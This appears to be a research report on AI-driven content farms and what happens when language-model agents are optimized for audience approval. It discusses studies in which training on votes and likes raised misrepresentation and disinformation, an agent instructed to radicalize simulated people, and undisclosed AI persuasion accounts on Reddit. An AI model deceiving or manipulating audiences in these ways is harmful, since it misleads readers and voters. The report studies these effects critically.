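Neylan, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Slop Machine*, examined at least 29 YouTube channels that published more than 7,300 videos between March and December 2025, roughly two a day for each channel. Most of the videos were made with InVideo, a tool that automates video production, and many still carried its logo. Different channels posted nearly identical videos with small changes in wording, probably because the operators had entered the same prompt several times and kept every result. Some operators do not read the output. DFRLab's *AI-generated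 YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* reports on a channel that left a language model's suggestions for further edits in its published video descriptions.

Low costs matter because most of these videos earn little. Smith and Maitland (2025), in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK’s Prime Minister and Government*, investigated 73 TikTok accounts for NewsGuard. In one week of December 2025, 28 of the accounts posted 161 videos that drew 606,000 views. At the $4 to $8 per thousand views that creators report TikTok pays, those 28 accounts would have earned $2,424 to $4,848 in total, or about $15 to $30 per video. That is too little to pay a person for a day's research and filming, but plenty for a video that software makes in minutes.

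The software can also add political claims that nobody chose. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* analysed 771 videos from the period around the country's 2025 election. Seventeen alleged missing or surplus ballots in Vancouver South, a district that had been renamed and redrawn by then. The researchers found no credible reports of problems there and suspect that a language model invented the story. If so, the model added the fraud claim to videos that the operator had ordered about the election.

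### From a trending story to an advertising payment

The Next Web's *AI slop has found politics* reported that by August 2026, AI-made "news" channels were drawing hundreds of thousands of views with invented stories about companies fleeing California. Many used AI presenters, but the network that Tani exposed in the news outlet Semafor that September used real people. It had around a dozen YouTube channels and more than 45 million views. Riddance AI, which tracks AI-made content, had spotted the pattern, and Tani followed the links to Virelox, a marketing company.

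Caleb Chan, who says he co-founded Virelox, previously ran a YouTube channel about finance with more than 200,000 subscribers. His company then offered to make clients' products go viral through "ghost creators", people paid to read its scripts on camera. He took credit for promoting an AI start-up's app this way. He seems to have found only in 2026 that videos critical of progressive politicians did well.

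The people behind such channels start by picking a trending story about a well-known Democrat, usually one about money or scandal. The title names the politician and adds a dramatic verb, often in capitals. According to one video's title, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking over hotel closures, but the video itself claimed the opposite.

The script comes next, and a language model appears to write it or help write it. Seven channels used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and many videos opened with a vague anecdote about a Democrat, followed by a date.

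An actor then reads the script. One of Virelox's casting calls asked for finished recordings within 24 hours, and another recent posting offered $26 per video. Riddance believes the network used actors to avoid the labels YouTube puts on AI-made videos. The channels gave the actors invented names and biographies, and presented two of the characters as a married couple.

Chan also wrote that if 26 accounts posted the same hashtag within ten minutes, the algorithm treated it as breaking news and promoted it. He said he had tested this nine times, but the only evidence is his own statement.

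After publishing a video, the operators can see who watched it. Tani found an internal dashboard that tracked several of the channels under the label "anti-Dem". On one channel, 85% of the audience was American and 80% was over 55. The operators earn a share of what advertisers pay YouTube. Tani estimates that a small organisation with such an audience can make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Assuming $4 per thousand views, 6,500 views would cover the actor's fee, and a video with 250,000 views would bring in $1,000.

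One presenter, known to viewers as "Felmon", moved from an anti-Trump channel to a pro-Trump one. The first channel, where one video got about 129,000 views, stopped posting in May 2026 as fewer of its videos drew large audiences. A few weeks later he appeared on the pro-Trump channel, New York Reports, with daily videos about the failures of Democrats.

Virelox denies much of this. In a statement to Semafor, Chan called it an independent publisher of commentary and news. He said it does not work for campaigns, ideological organisations or paying clients, and does not use deepfake presenters or spam bots. He said more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts work on the videos, and that Virelox had no connection with New York Reports and did not know who ran it. He did not answer a further list of detailed questions, and the company later took down its website.

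There is good evidence linking Virelox to the anti-Democrat channels. It includes the dashboard, which carried the name of Chan's other business, Casgains, and an actor who said "Casgains" was the broker that hired him. The actor, who played a character named "William", also called the videos "paid ads", which would imply a client, though he did not know who was paying him. The evidence about Felmon is weaker. Another channel in the network linked to Felmon's first channel, but nothing similar ties Virelox to New York Reports. His move therefore shows that a performer switched sides after an audience shrank, but not necessarily that a company made that decision.

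### Other farms, other messages

CSOH's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026), from an American centre that studies organised hate, describes Facebook pages that pose as small newsrooms in Seattle, New York and Washington. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found two YouTube channels with a deepfake of Jack Smith, the former special counsel, warning of legal trouble for Trump and his allies. The table compares these with the cases above and the Sri Lankan network described at the start.

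| Case and place | Scale | Source of income | Message | Evidence of a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab: Canadian channels, 2025, operators unknown | 42 YouTube channels, over 5 million views | Probably YouTube advertising | Election fraud, Alberta separatism, support for the Conservatives | Similar channels target other Western countries, where advertising is thought to pay more |
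| Smith and Maitland: anti-Labour accounts, 2025, operators unknown | 73 TikTok accounts, nearly 1 million followers | Possibly TikTok's payments for views | Invented taxes, fines and curfews | Mass production; 61 accounts could qualify for payment |
| ISD: pages aimed at the UK, 2025, Sri Lanka | 128 Facebook pages and groups, 1.6 million followers | Meta's payments to creators, course fees | Against migrants and Labour | The operator's own lessons on making money |
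| DFRLab: war news, 2025–26, operators unknown | 26 YouTube channels, over 1.8 billion views | Advertisements appeared; payment unconfirmed | Real and invented news about Ukraine and other conflicts | Channels changed subject together |
| CSOH: false American news sites, 2026, linked to Cambodia | 500 Facebook pages, 2.8 million followers, 39 websites | Google AdSense | Against Muslims and immigrants | Celebrity gossip and death hoaxes beside the politics |
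| Indicator: court-themed channels, operators unknown | Two Jack Smith channels, over 1 million views, in a niche of 24 channels with 1.7 billion | Probably YouTube advertising | Legal trouble for Trump's circle | They copy an already popular format |

Ten years after Veles, the Cambodian network makes money the same way, using Facebook posts to send readers to websites that earn AdSense payments. Only part of the network is firmly linked to Cambodia. Facebook discloses administrators' locations for 119 of the 500 pages, and 56 of those have at least one administrator in Cambodia. Registration records give a location for eight of the 39 websites, all in the same Cambodian province.

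Channels have found audiences in Canada for conflicting political messages. The channels that DFRLab studied favoured the Conservatives and Alberta's separation. Neylan and colleagues studied another 20 channels, which attacked Trump's tariffs and presented Canada as strong, and some of the channels' videos reached nearly a million views. In 2026 a further network of 20 channels, with nearly 40 million views, promoted secession and annexation by the United States, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Slopaganda* (2026). Eric Szeto, a reporter at the broadcaster CBC, told BTPM (2026) that he and his colleagues had found Dutch connections for at least three of the channels promoting secession.

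A message can therefore be profitable for reasons that have little to do with how many people agree with it. Its audience may be easy to reach, as conservative Facebook groups were for Arsov. Geeth Sooriyapura, who ran the Sri Lankan network, said that he targets "old people … because they are the ones who don’t like immigrants", DeSmog reports. He claims to have earned $300,000 from his pages, according to Tamil Guardian. Current events also influence the choice of message. The TikTok accounts invented a national curfew soon after Britain's government announced compulsory digital identity cards for workers, and 39 of the 73 accounts posted the story.

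### Telling a commercial motive from a political one

The rough test given earlier was whether an operator would switch to football content if it paid better. Investigators can rarely see that choice directly, so they look for signs of it.

A change of subject is one sign that a channel is run for money. Several of the war-news channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in summer and autumn 2025, then switched, at about the same time, to Ukraine and the United States. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing which conflicts get the most engagement. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found a channel on Spanish politics that had previously offered international news and gossip. Government propagandists also follow the news and can take over old accounts, so neither kind of change proves a commercial motive. A move from gossip to politics is still better evidence of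 one than a move from one war to another.

Operations that post messages on both sides are harder to interpret. Before the 2024 general election, six Facebook pages run from Nigeria targeted British voters on the left and right. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* (2024), experts treated the opposing messages as typical of Russian influence operations, not as a sign of indifference. The Internet Research Agency's vaccine tweets also took both sides.

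What an operator does over time may show whether the motive is money or politics. The students in Veles tried both sides and kept the one that made money. A Trump campaigner would have had no reason to test advertisements against him, and someone trying only to divide Americans would have had a reason to keep both sides. A message that stays fixed while others vary can also be a clue. The Nigerian network told left and right different things but pushed an anti-Ukraine line throughout, which suggests that somebody cared about that issue.

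Advertisements are weaker evidence of a commercial motive than they seem. YouTube ran them on the war-news videos, so it evidently considered the videos suitable for advertising, but DFRLab could not establish whether the owners received a share. TikTok does not disclose which accounts it pays. Even proof that a platform paid the owners would not rule out that a government was paying them too. A farm's costs may be better evidence. Clint Watts, a former FBI agent whom OCCRP consulted about Veles, most wanted to know where the starting money had come from. A farm that spends far more than it could earn, year after year, probably has a backer. In Veles, one young woman said it took €500 to start, which is an amount a person could save up.

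The most convincing evidence of a commercial motive comes from operators who publish against their own beliefs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a devout Muslim in Pakistan who makes anti-Muslim AI videos for British viewers and shares Quran verses on other accounts. He said he earned around $1,500 a month from one Facebook page. Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan of ISD, who found similar Facebook groups supporting the party Restore Britain, told PoliticsHome that their politics was "incidental" and the groups were "a vehicle to monetisation". Such contradictions are rarely documented because investigators must first identify the owner, which they have not done in four of the six cases in the table.

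When researchers cannot identify a channel's owner, they infer its motive from its output. Eva Maitland of NewsGuard told DW's *Fact check* (2025) that large numbers of cheap, repetitive videos suggest the operators want income more than they want to change minds. That is reasonable, but Neylan and colleagues point out that a Chinese influence operation called Shadow Play had used much the same methods. They could not decide whether the 29 channels they studied existed for revenue or for influence. The channels had no clear geopolitical loyalty, and their videos about the Philippines often had boastful titles and incoherent contents. Neylan and colleagues raise the possibility that the operators were building an audience first and would add the intended message later. An audience gathered for advertising would be just as useful to a propagandist, so even a correct judgment about motive could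 become outdated.

### How many farms, and how many viewers?

These cases are not a random sample. ISD came across the Sri Lankan network while monitoring hate speech against migrants, so it was likely to find pages hostile to migrants. Most of the known farms attack politicians of the left or centre-left, including Clinton, Starmer, Carney and several American Democrats. That could reflect what sells, what investigators look for, or both. Investigators also catch careless operators more easily, so more careful ones might never appear in a report. The Sri Lankan pages repeatedly wrote "fallow" for "follow", and ten of the ghost-creator channels used the same piece of music.

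A systematic survey would avoid part of this problem. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports an October 2025 measurement of misinformation on six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, including how much of it was AI-generated and whether it earned money. But such a survey still would not count content farms, because they also publish accurate stories and much misinformation comes from people who believe it.

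Exposure does not reliably stop content farms. Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025) reports at least 45 new false claims in the three months after Full Fact, a British fact-checker, first exposed the format, including one about a £500 tax on Christmas decorations. In May 2026 the BBC found more pages with British names and Sri Lankan operators, according to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026).

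The view counts, like the number of farms, call for caution. One channel accounts for over a billion of the war-news network's 1.8 billion views. These are lifetime totals, but some of the accounts are years older than the network and probably changed purpose in 2025, so some of the views may come from unrelated videos. For that reason, Indicator excluded a channel with over 800 million views from its total.

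View counts also don't show how many people watched. If the average viewer of the ghost-creator network had watched 20 of its videos, its 45 million views would represent 2.25 million people. Victoire Rio of the research group What To Fix told Smith and Maitland that content farms often run fake accounts to provide early engagement, so some views may not come from people. Riddance thought that most of the ghost-creator network's commenters were real, but it could not rule out a network of fake ones too sophisticated for it to detect.

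## What happens when language-model agents compete for an audience?

Content farm owners see which content earned money and make more like it. An operator can automate this by training a language model on the messages that people preferred. Some researchers have tried this in simulations, while others have studied platforms where thousands of language-model agents post to one another.

### Training a model on what an audience prefers

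In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The models had three tasks:

- Sales: write a pitch for an electronics product, using its Amazon description
- Elections: write a short campaign speech for a congressional candidate, using the candidate's biography
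- Social media: write a post about a news article that will get as many likes as possible

All the instructions told the models to stay faithful to the source text.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 characters. The paper prints two of them as examples, Dorothy from the film *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each source text, the model wrote two messages, reasoning in writing before each. Every character read both messages, commented on them and picked one.

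El and Zou tried two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the message that most characters picked, together with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other. Training then makes the kept text more likely in future by lowering a number called the loss:

loss = −log P(winning message | source text)

The loss falls as the model gives the winning message a higher probability. *Text feedback* adds a second task, which is to predict what each of the 20 characters wrote about the two messages:

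loss = −log P(winning message | source text) − Σ log P(comment | source text, both messages)

Votes show only which pitch won, so comments can add information about which part of it worked. A training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, which a small business could afford.

### What the training changed

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new source texts, so a share of 50% means no improvement. After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of simulated purchases, 54.9% of votes and 52.4% of likes. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%, respectively.

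A stronger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before training and after text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
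| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and the same nine rose after rejection fine-tuning. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

The largest headline figure in *Moloch's Bargain* is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. This figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% of posts before training to 4.79% after, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell, and Qwen's rate after training was still lower than Llama's had been before training.

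Some of the other headline comparisons combine results from different training runs. Llama's sales rose by 6.3% after rejection fine-tuning, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in the same run. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation reported beside the sales gain comes from Llama after text feedback. The election comparison pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The "6.3% increase in sales" also means only that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

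Rejection fine-tuning left Qwen's share of purchases at 50.08%, but misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from roughly 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15. Success with customers can't have caused this increase, because sales hardly improved. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might increase misrepresentation whichever message wins. El and Zou could have tested this by training another model on randomly chosen messages, but they did not.

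The checks for harm were also crude. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number not in the source. This rule catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct figure from another source and miss an invented quotation. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". When El and Zou labelled 20 messages per check by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 18 for most checks and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

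### Votes, sales and likes

Only some of these results concern political side effects. The goal in the election task is to win votes, so if a model learns to write about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" because that wins votes, it is working as a campaign tool. The sales task has a commercial goal, but the harm was false claims about products, which isn't a political effect.

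The social media task is closest to this report's subject, since the model wrote about news to get likes. But El and Zou checked only the campaign speeches for populist language, so their experiment doesn't show whether training for likes makes posts more partisan.

The experiment also involved less competition than its title suggests. Each model competed with its own drafts during training and with an earlier version of itself afterwards, and no rival adapted in response. El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but showing one would require several rounds in which different models learned from each other's success.

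They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, which accepted the sales and social media data but rejected the election data as unsafe. The service therefore restricts training for political goals, but not for other goals that could have political side effects.

Other training has had less effect on honesty. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for serving a business's interests, and its rate of deception rose by only 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The training lasted 50 steps, so a longer run might have had a larger effect.

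### How well simulated audiences represent people

El and Zou repeated their experiment with an audience of characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Averaged across both models and training methods, populist language again rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Disinformation on social media rose by 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience. Several of the harms therefore depend on the simulated audience, although Qwen's social media disinformation still rose from 2.70% to 4.79% after text feedback.

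The only test on real people used sales pitches by Llama after text feedback, and did not cover the speeches or social media posts. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of pitches and said which would make them more likely to buy, but they spent no money. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated the 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it appears.

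Real readers might punish some of the inventions that the simulated ones rewarded, as El and Zou mention. A simulated reader who sees only two posts cannot know that the death toll was 78, but someone who follows the news might. More generally, *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that language models reproduce whatever was common in their training text, so simulated answers tend to converge on common responses and represent marginalised groups poorly.

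### What agents do on a platform of their own

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied agents that were already talking to each other on Chirper.ai, rather than simulating an audience. The site resembles X, but all its users are language-model agents. Most begin with a short description of their personality, then decide for themselves what to post and whom to follow, and they keep a memory of what they have done. The study covers 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024.

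The agents formed clusters. They were almost twice as likely to follow agents whose posts resembled their own, and connected agents became more alike over the following year. This also happened among 4,805 agents that started without a personality description. Hashemi and Macy see this as consistent with social influence. But the agents' posts also became easier to recognise as machine-written over time, so some of the growing similarity might come from all the agents drifting towards one style.

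About 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once. For four fifths of these agents, toxic posts drew slightly less engagement than their other posts, while for the rest they drew far more. If owners had made each agent repeat whatever drew the most engagement, most of these agents would have become less toxic and the rest more so.

Far more agents leaned liberal (7,185) than conservative (943). On a standard measure of political polarisation, the agents scored 0.78, compared with 0.33–0.42 in human networks. That score excludes agents without a clear leaning, which may have raised it. On two of three measures, the agents kept to their own political side less than people do. An index of how strongly users connect with their own side, where 0 means politics makes no difference and 1 means nobody follows the other side, was 0.13 for the agents and 0.58 for people.

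These agents had no commercial goal but could still form clusters and take political sides. The study cannot show what effect adding one would have.

### Money and politics on Moltbook

Money matters more on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People run the agents on their own computers. By default, each agent downloads an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and follows it.

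*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first 61 days were financial transactions, mostly short commands for claiming units of a cryptocurrency token. Outside developers had introduced the scheme, and owners set up their agents to take part. On 9 February, the busiest day, these transactions made up 96% of 371,221 posts. This resembles spam bots flooding a hashtag, except that the posts are transactions rather than advertisements.

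In the remaining posts, agents mostly discussed AI tools and working with other agents (29%), cryptocurrency and finance (11%), Moltbook itself (9%), and consciousness and identity (7%). Accounts with something to promote could still become prominent. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by how much they connected others. Two of the top three accounts belonged to a culture magazine, and a tipping bot and a token-launching service appear further down the list.

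Politics was a minor subject. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used a language model to classify 673,127 posts and found that 2.5% were political. If token transactions were as common in this data as in Ayan's, politics would make up about 7% of the remaining posts. The paper classified 42% of the political posts as propaganda, meaning they used persuasive techniques to push an agenda.

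Only 1.5% of agents posted any of this propaganda, and ten of them produced 24% of it. Some of it appeared in communities with names such as "26elections" and "gotv", short for "get out the vote". This looks more like the work of owners who wanted political agents than like an aggregate effect. The propaganda also had little visible influence on other agents, since 69% of the comments under these posts were neither political nor propaganda.

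Moltbook's agents may not have received enough feedback to learn what attracts an audience. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes and that 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. The site's instructions influenced agents more than the audience did. Agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until the site made voting an explicit step in their checklist. Without votes, there is little to show which content is successful enough to copy, unless the owners track results elsewhere.

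*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that discussions of philosophy and identity drew more comments on average than technical ones. An agent seeking attention from other agents would apparently do better to post about the nature of consciousness than about immigration, so results from Moltbook may be a poor guide to what would work on people.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from agents. People can post through agent accounts, and 10a Labs recorded spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Ayan notes that outsiders can't tell an autonomous agent from one that a person directs.

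### Agents that push each other, and agents that agree

Agents could also make each other more extreme. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* with 3,309 simulated people, whose characteristics came from respondents to a large American survey. Each simulated person talked for 30 turns with a second agent that tried to make one of that person's beliefs more extreme. Both agents ran on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that El and Zou used.

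The second agent succeeded on measures that included affective polarisation and willingness to give money to the cause. It was more successful when it reinforced a belief the simulated person already considered important than when it promoted one they considered unimportant. Related beliefs also became stronger.

Some of the changes are hard to take literally. The unimportant beliefs were statements such as "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches", yet agents that heard them promoted also became more willing to go to war. The simulated people may partly have been going along with the conversation. However, Seckin and colleagues point out that answers about an unrelated, unimportant belief stayed fairly stable when the second agent promoted an important one. The second agent also had instructions to radicalise its partner, so the experiment did not test whether a sales agent would discover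 for itself that extreme beliefs help it sell.

Simulated agents often move towards agreement unless researchers instruct them otherwise. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), an earlier study by Chuang and colleagues found that connected agents tended towards an accurate consensus and split into camps only when told to favour evidence for their existing views. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) notes that language models flatter their users and generally avoid intense conflict. But *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) reports that polarisation and echo chambers have emerged in other simulations. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the agents, so none of these simulations is a good forecast of what commercial agents will do.

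Agents can improve a discussion among people. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, first simulated Reddit discussions on subjects such as gaming and relationships. The agents' comments were more positive and less toxic than the human originals, but also much more alike. They then placed agents in online discussions among 221 students. When agents took part, 21–27% of participants got no reply, compared with 63% without agents, and the students' own comments covered a wider range of ideas. These agents were there to take part in the discussion, and agents promoting a product might have a different effect.

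### A political forum after the release of ChatGPT

Evidence from a real political forum is mixed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* examines r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gavin Wang and his colleagues collected 6.9 million posts and comments from September 2022 to March 2023 and from the same months a year earlier, so that they could subtract seasonal changes.

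Each comment received a score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how its phrases compared with speeches in Congress. "Gun violence", for example, is more common in speeches by Democrats, and "illegal immigrants" in speeches by Republicans. After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal and conservative authors each moved about 0.003 further towards their own side's end of the scale. The scores are so tightly bunched that this shift would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. At the same time, hostility and toxicity fell slightly on both sides.

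Wang and his colleagues attribute the growing divide to chatbots' tendency to agree with people. Human raters reward agreeable answers during training, so a chatbot that helps write a reply tends to echo the post it is replying to. Comments that appeared to be AI-assisted did move towards the post's position. This made replies to allies more one-sided and replies to opponents more moderate, but the first effect was stronger.

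If this explanation is right, the divide is a political side effect of a commercial product. OpenAI wanted to satisfy users and did not intend to divide the forum further. Unlike a sales agent, however, ChatGPT did not post on Reddit by itself. People decided what to ask it and whether to use the answer.

The explanation depends on a poor detector of AI-written text. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human, although ChatGPT was available for just three of the twelve months in the data. The researchers classed the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted, whatever the true share was. The shift does not depend on the detector, but it might have another cause, such as the US midterm elections, which took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The researchers found no similar shift when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates, including one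 three weeks before the release.

They also warn that comments do not reveal beliefs. The shift was concentrated among less active authors, who also showed stronger signs of using AI. Some may have posted more partisan text without changing their minds.

### The missing field study

As of December 2026, no published field study appears to have followed many deployed commercial agents and measured their political effects. The nearest example is a University of Zurich experiment described in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts were meant to change people's minds, not to sell anything.

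Studying commercial agents would be harder, because outsiders seldom know which accounts are agents or what their owners trained them to do. The companies that run the agents presumably know both and can see which posts bring in money. But they would have to survey readers to find out whether those posts also changed anyone's politics.

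## How much of a shift in public opinion can be traced to these agents?

Nearly all the direct measurements of changed opinions come from experiments on feed ranking, and the changes are small. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on X's ranking moved answers to some political questions by about five to seven percentage points, while Meta's experiments found no change in attitudes. Researchers studying spam bots and content farms have mostly counted posts and views, so guesses about their influence can differ widely.

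People who argue about that influence are often talking about different quantities:

- *production*: how much material the agents publish
- *exposure*: how much of it people see
- *concentration*: whether many people see a little of it or a few people see a lot
- *effect*: what it changes in the people who see it

Music streaming shows how large the gap between production and exposure can be. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the true figures were 2% and 85%, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.3% of all streams. Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so the gap might be smaller on a service that promoted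 them.

AI-generated music accounts for little listening, but it reaches many people. Deezer (2026) reported in November that 57% of people had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users thought they had none. These figures don't show whether the tracks changed anyone's taste in music.

### Who sees false and extreme content

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate greatly overstates exposure. One common mistake is to quote a view count without the platform's total. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 drew 776.3 million views, which was 0.04% of all views on the platform there that quarter. The ten biggest posts of the Sri Lankan network drew 45 million views, which would be about 0.002% of the same total.

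Much of what people see on Facebook has nothing to do with politics, though, so a content farm's share of political posts will be larger than its share of all posts. Budak and colleagues also cite two studies that use other totals. In one, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. In the other, which included television, fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet.

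Averages also hide how concentrated exposure is. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 users had 10,000 such exposures between them, the average would be ten links per user, but ten of them would have seen 800 each and the other 990 about two each. Exposure to Russian influence accounts was similarly concentrated, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of exposures.

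Heavy consumers of this material often seek it out. On YouTube, viewers of extremist channels were more likely to have previously expressed strong racial resentment or hostile sexism, and only 0.4% of the site's recommendations led to such channels. Because a message's effects on attitudes tend to fade quickly, seeing two dubious links probably has little lasting effect on a typical user.

This is good evidence against the idea that bots and content farms have misled the public on a large scale. It has less bearing on feed ranking and ad delivery, which affect almost every user and mostly choose among ordinary posts. For example, an angry but accurate post by a member of Congress would not appear in counts of untrustworthy or extremist sources. Demand is also hard to separate from ranking because, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge, past recommendations can influence what people seek out.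 They think the risk of harm is greatest among the few heavy consumers, and probably higher outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms moderate less and researchers have little data.

Not all researchers accept that the problem is small. Scientific American described a "vigorous debate" among them and cited another commentary in *Nature* arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

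### Why more supply may not mean more belief

Generative AI has enormously increased the production of misinformation, but Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, not supply, limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already free and plentiful, and most went unnoticed. People who want them can find them easily, partly because almost any story will do if it supports the general narrative they favor. AI also doesn't give anyone more time to read, and reaching people is still expensive.

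Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better-made misinformation would change much, since AI can improve reliable news as well. Suppose people see 50 reliable articles for every false one. If AI makes reliable articles 1% more appealing, they gain half a view for every 50. The false article would have to become 50% more appealing to gain as much. They estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to increase by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to match its gain in views.

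The cost of reaching people matters less for commercial agents than for campaigns that buy or build an audience, because a ranked feed will distribute a stranger's post for free if enough people react to it. Cheap production then allows more attempts. If one video in 1,000 finds a large audience, a person who makes five a month will wait almost 17 years for a success on average, while software that makes 1,000 a month will have about one a month. Total attention is finite, so each success takes viewers from something else. Mass production could therefore change which political messages people see without increasing the time they spend on politics.

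Experiments on persuasion usually don't measure how many people the material would reach. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University experiment in which 632 people considered a fictional ballot measure, and deepfakes influenced them about as much as real media did. This result applies only to people who have seen the material. It also gives the sceptics some support, since the deepfakes were no more persuasive than real media.

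### The 2026 midterm elections

AI has so far played a smaller role in elections than some people predicted. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that traditional influences had mattered more than generative AI.

The American midterms of November 2026 were a bigger test. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The project found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, so it considers the count too low. After the election, Deck reported that spending on AI-generated ads had risen to more than 3,000 times the 2024 level and that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90% of the ads (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated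 ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas.

A result like this rules out only a decisive effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and they were not randomly assigned to races. If an advertisement moved 1% of voters in a race decided by five points, the result would not reveal it. These campaigns were also seeking votes, so their advertisements are not political side effects. Still, if $187 million spent on deliberate persuasion produced no obvious swing, it seems unlikely that videos made for advertising income decided many races.

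People also made only modest use of chatbots for election information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In two collections of chatbot conversations, 5–18% of queries were political, and users asked for facts much more often than for advice on whom to support.

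### What experiments on individuals miss

Part of the sceptical case rests on experiments that change the feeds of some users and compare those users with everyone else. Both groups see posts by the same creators. If ranking has changed what those creators write, it has changed the feeds of both groups, and the comparison cannot measure that effect.

Suppose that without ranking, 10% of the posts in people's feeds would be hostile. Ranking adds 20 percentage points because creators learn that hostile posts do better, and another 10 because the ranking system picks hostile posts more often than others. The platform then switches ranking off for 1% of users.

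| Feed | Hostile posts |
|---|---|
| The 99% who still have ranking | 40% |
| The 1% without ranking | 30% |
| Everyone, if nobody had ranking and creators had adjusted | 10% |

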